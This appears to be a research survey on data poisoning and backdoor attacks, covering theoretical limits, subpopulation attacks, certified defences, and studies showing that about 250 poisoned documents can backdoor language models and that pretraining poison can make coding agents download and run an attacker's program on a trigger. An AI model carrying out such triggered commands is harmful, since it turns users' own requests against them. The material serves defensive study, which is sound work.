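In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved that seeing the training set can make an attacker more powerful against the lasso, an L1-penalised regression that also selects features. They compared two attackers who know the learning algorithm and the distribution of the data, only one of whom sees the training set before attacking. Both can add the same number of records of limited size, and both succeed if the lasso selects different features as a result. The proof holds under certain conditions on Gaussian data. In some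 of their experiments, even knowing 20% of the records gave an attacker little advantage over knowing none. Deng and colleagues suggest that defenders therefore have a security reason to keep training data private.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that a defender who cannot keep the data secret can compensate by collecting more of it. An algorithm that withstands attackers who cannot see the data also withstands attackers who can, if the defender runs it on a random subsample of a larger dataset. Those attackers don't know which records the defender will draw, so they cannot tailor the poison to them.

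The two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues keep the dataset size fixed in their comparison. In Blanc and Valiant's general proof, the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of the original number of records, so 1,000 records become a trillion, before constant factors. For one task they cite, testing the mean of a Gaussian, the dataset must grow from n records to at least about n^(4/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a defender who cannot easily collect more data.

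### Harm that the average hides

If a guarantee limits the rise in average error to Δ, the error on a group that makes up a share p of the inputs can still rise by Δ/p. A limit of one percentage point therefore allows the model to fail on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the inputs. For inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger, p is zero, so the limit provides no protection.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how little a backdoor changes accuracy on clean data in a small model that they solve exactly. In this model, a single neuron is trained to separate two Gaussian classes after an attacker has added a trigger to a share π of one class and changed the labels. The change in accuracy is of order π², which at π = 1% is 0.01 percentage points times a constant.

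In one comparison, an attacker using a hundredth of the poison needed a trigger ten times as strong to succeed against a linear model, but only about three times as strong against a model that learns a feature of its own. The linear model responds only to the shift in the average of the poisoned class, while the learned feature detects the trigger. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same ordering. Testing robustness on linear models may therefore make neural networks look safer than they are.

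Voting certificates do cover individual inputs, including those with a trigger, as does the L2 penalty's bound for convex losses with limited gradients.

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove a limit on how well any learning algorithm can resist targeted attacks. Suppose training on m randomly drawn records has a small but non-negligible chance of producing a model that fails on a chosen input. An attacker who sees all the records can then make that failure almost certain by replacing about √m of them, up to logarithmic factors, with correctly labelled records.

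Coin tosses show why so few changes are enough. A million tosses give more than 501,000 heads only about 2% of the time. But nearly every result has at least 499,000 heads, so turning about 2,000 tails (0.2% of the tosses) into heads is enough to pass 501,000. Each altered toss still looks ordinary. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist, but not that an attacker could find them efficiently. It also does not rule out voting certificates that cover more than √m changes, but these are possible only on inputs where failure after training on fresh data would be extremely rare.

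### Poisoning one group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on groups of similar inputs. The attacker does not know the training set and cannot change the inputs the finished model receives. The attacker sorts a separate sample of data into groups, picks one, and adds examples from it to the training data with false labels.

One experiment divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into 100 groups and attacked a large network with one false example for every genuine one in the target group. In the five worst-hit groups, the error rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points. Each attack used about 180 false images, less than 1% of the training set, and the error on all other images rose by only 1.3 points. Although these were the most vulnerable groups, an attacker can choose which group to target.

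Jagielski and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for learners that divide the data into k groups and decide how to label each group from that group's records alone. The smallest group has at most n/k of the n records. An attacker who adds the same number with the opposite label leaves the learner with an even split, so it returns the unpoisoned model less than half the time. With a million records and 1,000 groups, this takes at most 1,000 forged records, or 0.1% of the data. The argument is the same as Kearns and Li's, with a whole group in place of the single input v.

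The theorem covers methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, and some evidence suggests that neural networks behave similarly. The experiments suggest that networks do not follow it exactly, because some groups were hard to attack and accuracy did not fall to zero for any group. The theorem also assumes that no person checks the results.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM and SEVER on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. They gave both defences the exact number of forged images. The table shows the rise in error, in percentage points, for four groups when there were two forged images for every genuine one.

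| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Second | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Third | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Fourth | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM removed the damage in one group and slightly increased it in another. It can fail when forged points are a small enough fraction of the whole dataset to seem safe but a majority of the group under attack. In a synthetic example with three groups of 20 genuine points, the attacker adds 30 forged points to the second group. These make up a third of all the data but 60% of that group, so the genuine points there fit worst and TRIM discards them.

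### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

It can be unclear what a defence against backdoors should remove. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else made the classifier more likely to label it a cat. Yet every training label was correct, and a photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible.

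Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image could make a model trained on the original ImageNet data classify it as "tennis ball". They also cite work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a classifier more likely to label them as deer. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. For example, a dataset with many photographs of cats in hats could come from a world where cats often wear hats or from an attacker who added the hats.

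Every defence against backdoors therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it:

- Some defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal representation. Attackers who know this can design examples that blend in.
- Some assume that the trigger is small, which a hat is not.
- Some assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data. Correctly labelled poison can help.
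- Voting assumes that the model can do well using only patterns that appear in many examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real datasets.

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature, the one for which an extra example changes the model's predictions most. It worked against a range of standard attacks. But they give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. They argue that any feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger. That justifies treating the feature as a risk, but if its examples were removed, the model would still lose its ability to recognise the breed.

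### The cost to rare but genuine records

Resisting poison conflicts with learning from rare cases because of what a certificate guarantees. Suppose 0.5% of the patients in a dataset have a rare disease, and a certificate proves that changing up to 1% of the records cannot alter the model's diagnosis of a new patient. Deleting every patient with the disease is one such change, so the model would give the same diagnosis if it had been trained without them. If that diagnosis is right, the model must be able to reach it from other patients' records.

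If a prediction is certified against 50 inserted records, 50 genuine records of a new kind of fraud cannot change it either. A defender can lower the certified number so that the model learns faster from small groups of records, but forged records will then also change its predictions more easily.

Weaker defences have the same problem in a less exact form. Trimming can drop a small group, and a penalty that suppresses a backdoor also suppresses a genuine pattern of the same size. Removing all the poison does not necessarily prevent the harm. In the face experiments, a sanitisation method called activation clustering removed every forged image along with some genuine ones, 25.7% of the training set in total. The attack still raised the target group's error by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 22.2 without the defence. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the loss of training data.

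Small groups in the data are often social groups. On the census data, an attack on Black women who had finished high school lowered the model's accuracy for them from 91.4% to 76.7%. Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking models on carefully labelled validation data that cover the groups at risk. This would detect the damage only in groups the defender had thought to include.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

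Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general rule for how much poison a defence can withstand. Suppose the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a certain input accurately. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

N/n

poisoned examples for that input, up to a constant factor. If a task takes 1,000 examples to learn and the training set has 50,000, the limit is around 50. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

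Wang and colleagues prove the rule for pure memorisation. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common inputs whose labels have nothing to do with one another. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input. In a training set of 100,000, that input appears about 100 times, so an attacker can control all the information the learner has about its label by changing about 100 examples, which agrees with N/n. They also prove the rule for matching known clusters to their labels and for a type of classification with Gaussian data.

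They support the conjecture with a more general argument about telling two distributions apart. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart, while an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing about δN of the N examples. If δ is 1%, the learner needs at least about 100 clean examples, and the attacker can succeed by changing about 1% of the data.

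The hidden constant can be large when genuine labels are noisy, so the rule is a better guide for tasks with clear labels. Suppose the correct label for an input appears only 51% of the time. A majority vote then needs about 4,100 labels to be right 90% of the time, so with a million labels N/n is about 244. But the correct label leads by about 20,000 in a million, so an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 labels to overturn the majority.

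If the conjecture holds, voting is close to the best possible defence. A defender can divide N examples into N/n parts, where n is just enough examples to train an accurate model, and an attacker must corrupt a sizeable share of the parts to change the result. Improving the defence then means lowering n. Wang and colleagues did this with better data augmentation, which doubled the number of changes that voting could certify on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

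Kearns and Li had already linked robustness to the number of examples a learner needs. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), their general method tolerates a poison fraction of about log(s)/s, where s is the number of clean examples the original learner needs. With s = 1,000, that is about 0.7%. Roughly one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples is then free of poison, so a learner that trains on enough batches is likely to train on a clean one.

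### Two hundred and fifty documents

Under the conjecture, a good defence can tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, but ordinary training may not be able to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to see how the amount of clean data affects a backdoor. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount.

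Each poisoned document began with an extract from a genuine one, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues counted it as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, increased by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model on more than 20 times as much clean text therefore gave it no visible protection.

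The same pattern appeared when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Reducing the fraction of poisoned documents, ε, may not reduce the harm when no clean document contains the trigger, which is a problem for guarantees stated in terms of that fraction. In the approximate bound on distortion, ε · G/c, a smaller ε means less harm as long as the curvature c stays the same. But without clean documents containing the trigger, the curvature in that direction may come almost entirely from the poisoned documents. It then shrinks along with ε, so the ratio does not improve. This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the bound does not hold for large networks.

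A fixed fraction also allows more poison as datasets grow. A defence designed for ε = 0.1% would have to withstand 260 million poisoned tokens in the largest model's training data, about 600 times as many as the attack used. If its guarantee covers only average error, the defence could meet that standard and still leave the backdoor in place.

Guarantees stated as a number of records fit this threat better, but they are hard to meet. A differentially private learner would need ε′ = 0.004 to limit the rise in the probability of harm to a factor of e after 250 changes. With voting, 501 unanimous models could withstand 250 inserted documents. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with about 520 million, enough to train only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

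Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors in models much smaller than the leading ones, and did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They also used ordinary training rather than robust methods, so their results do not show what the best defence could achieve.

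### Later tests on agents

*SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make AI agents take harmful actions. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion parameters, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. No backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this backdoor needed several times 250 examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are weaker evidence about dilution than the Llama experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

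In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset with documents linking a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They then trained the resulting models on clean data to work as command-line agents. The most effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and such a path could occur in a user's own request.

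After all the clean training, the largest model (four billion parameters) issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

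Hu and colleagues still had some success poisoning the largest model when they reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the training text. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiments show that larger models were easier to poison but do not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows.
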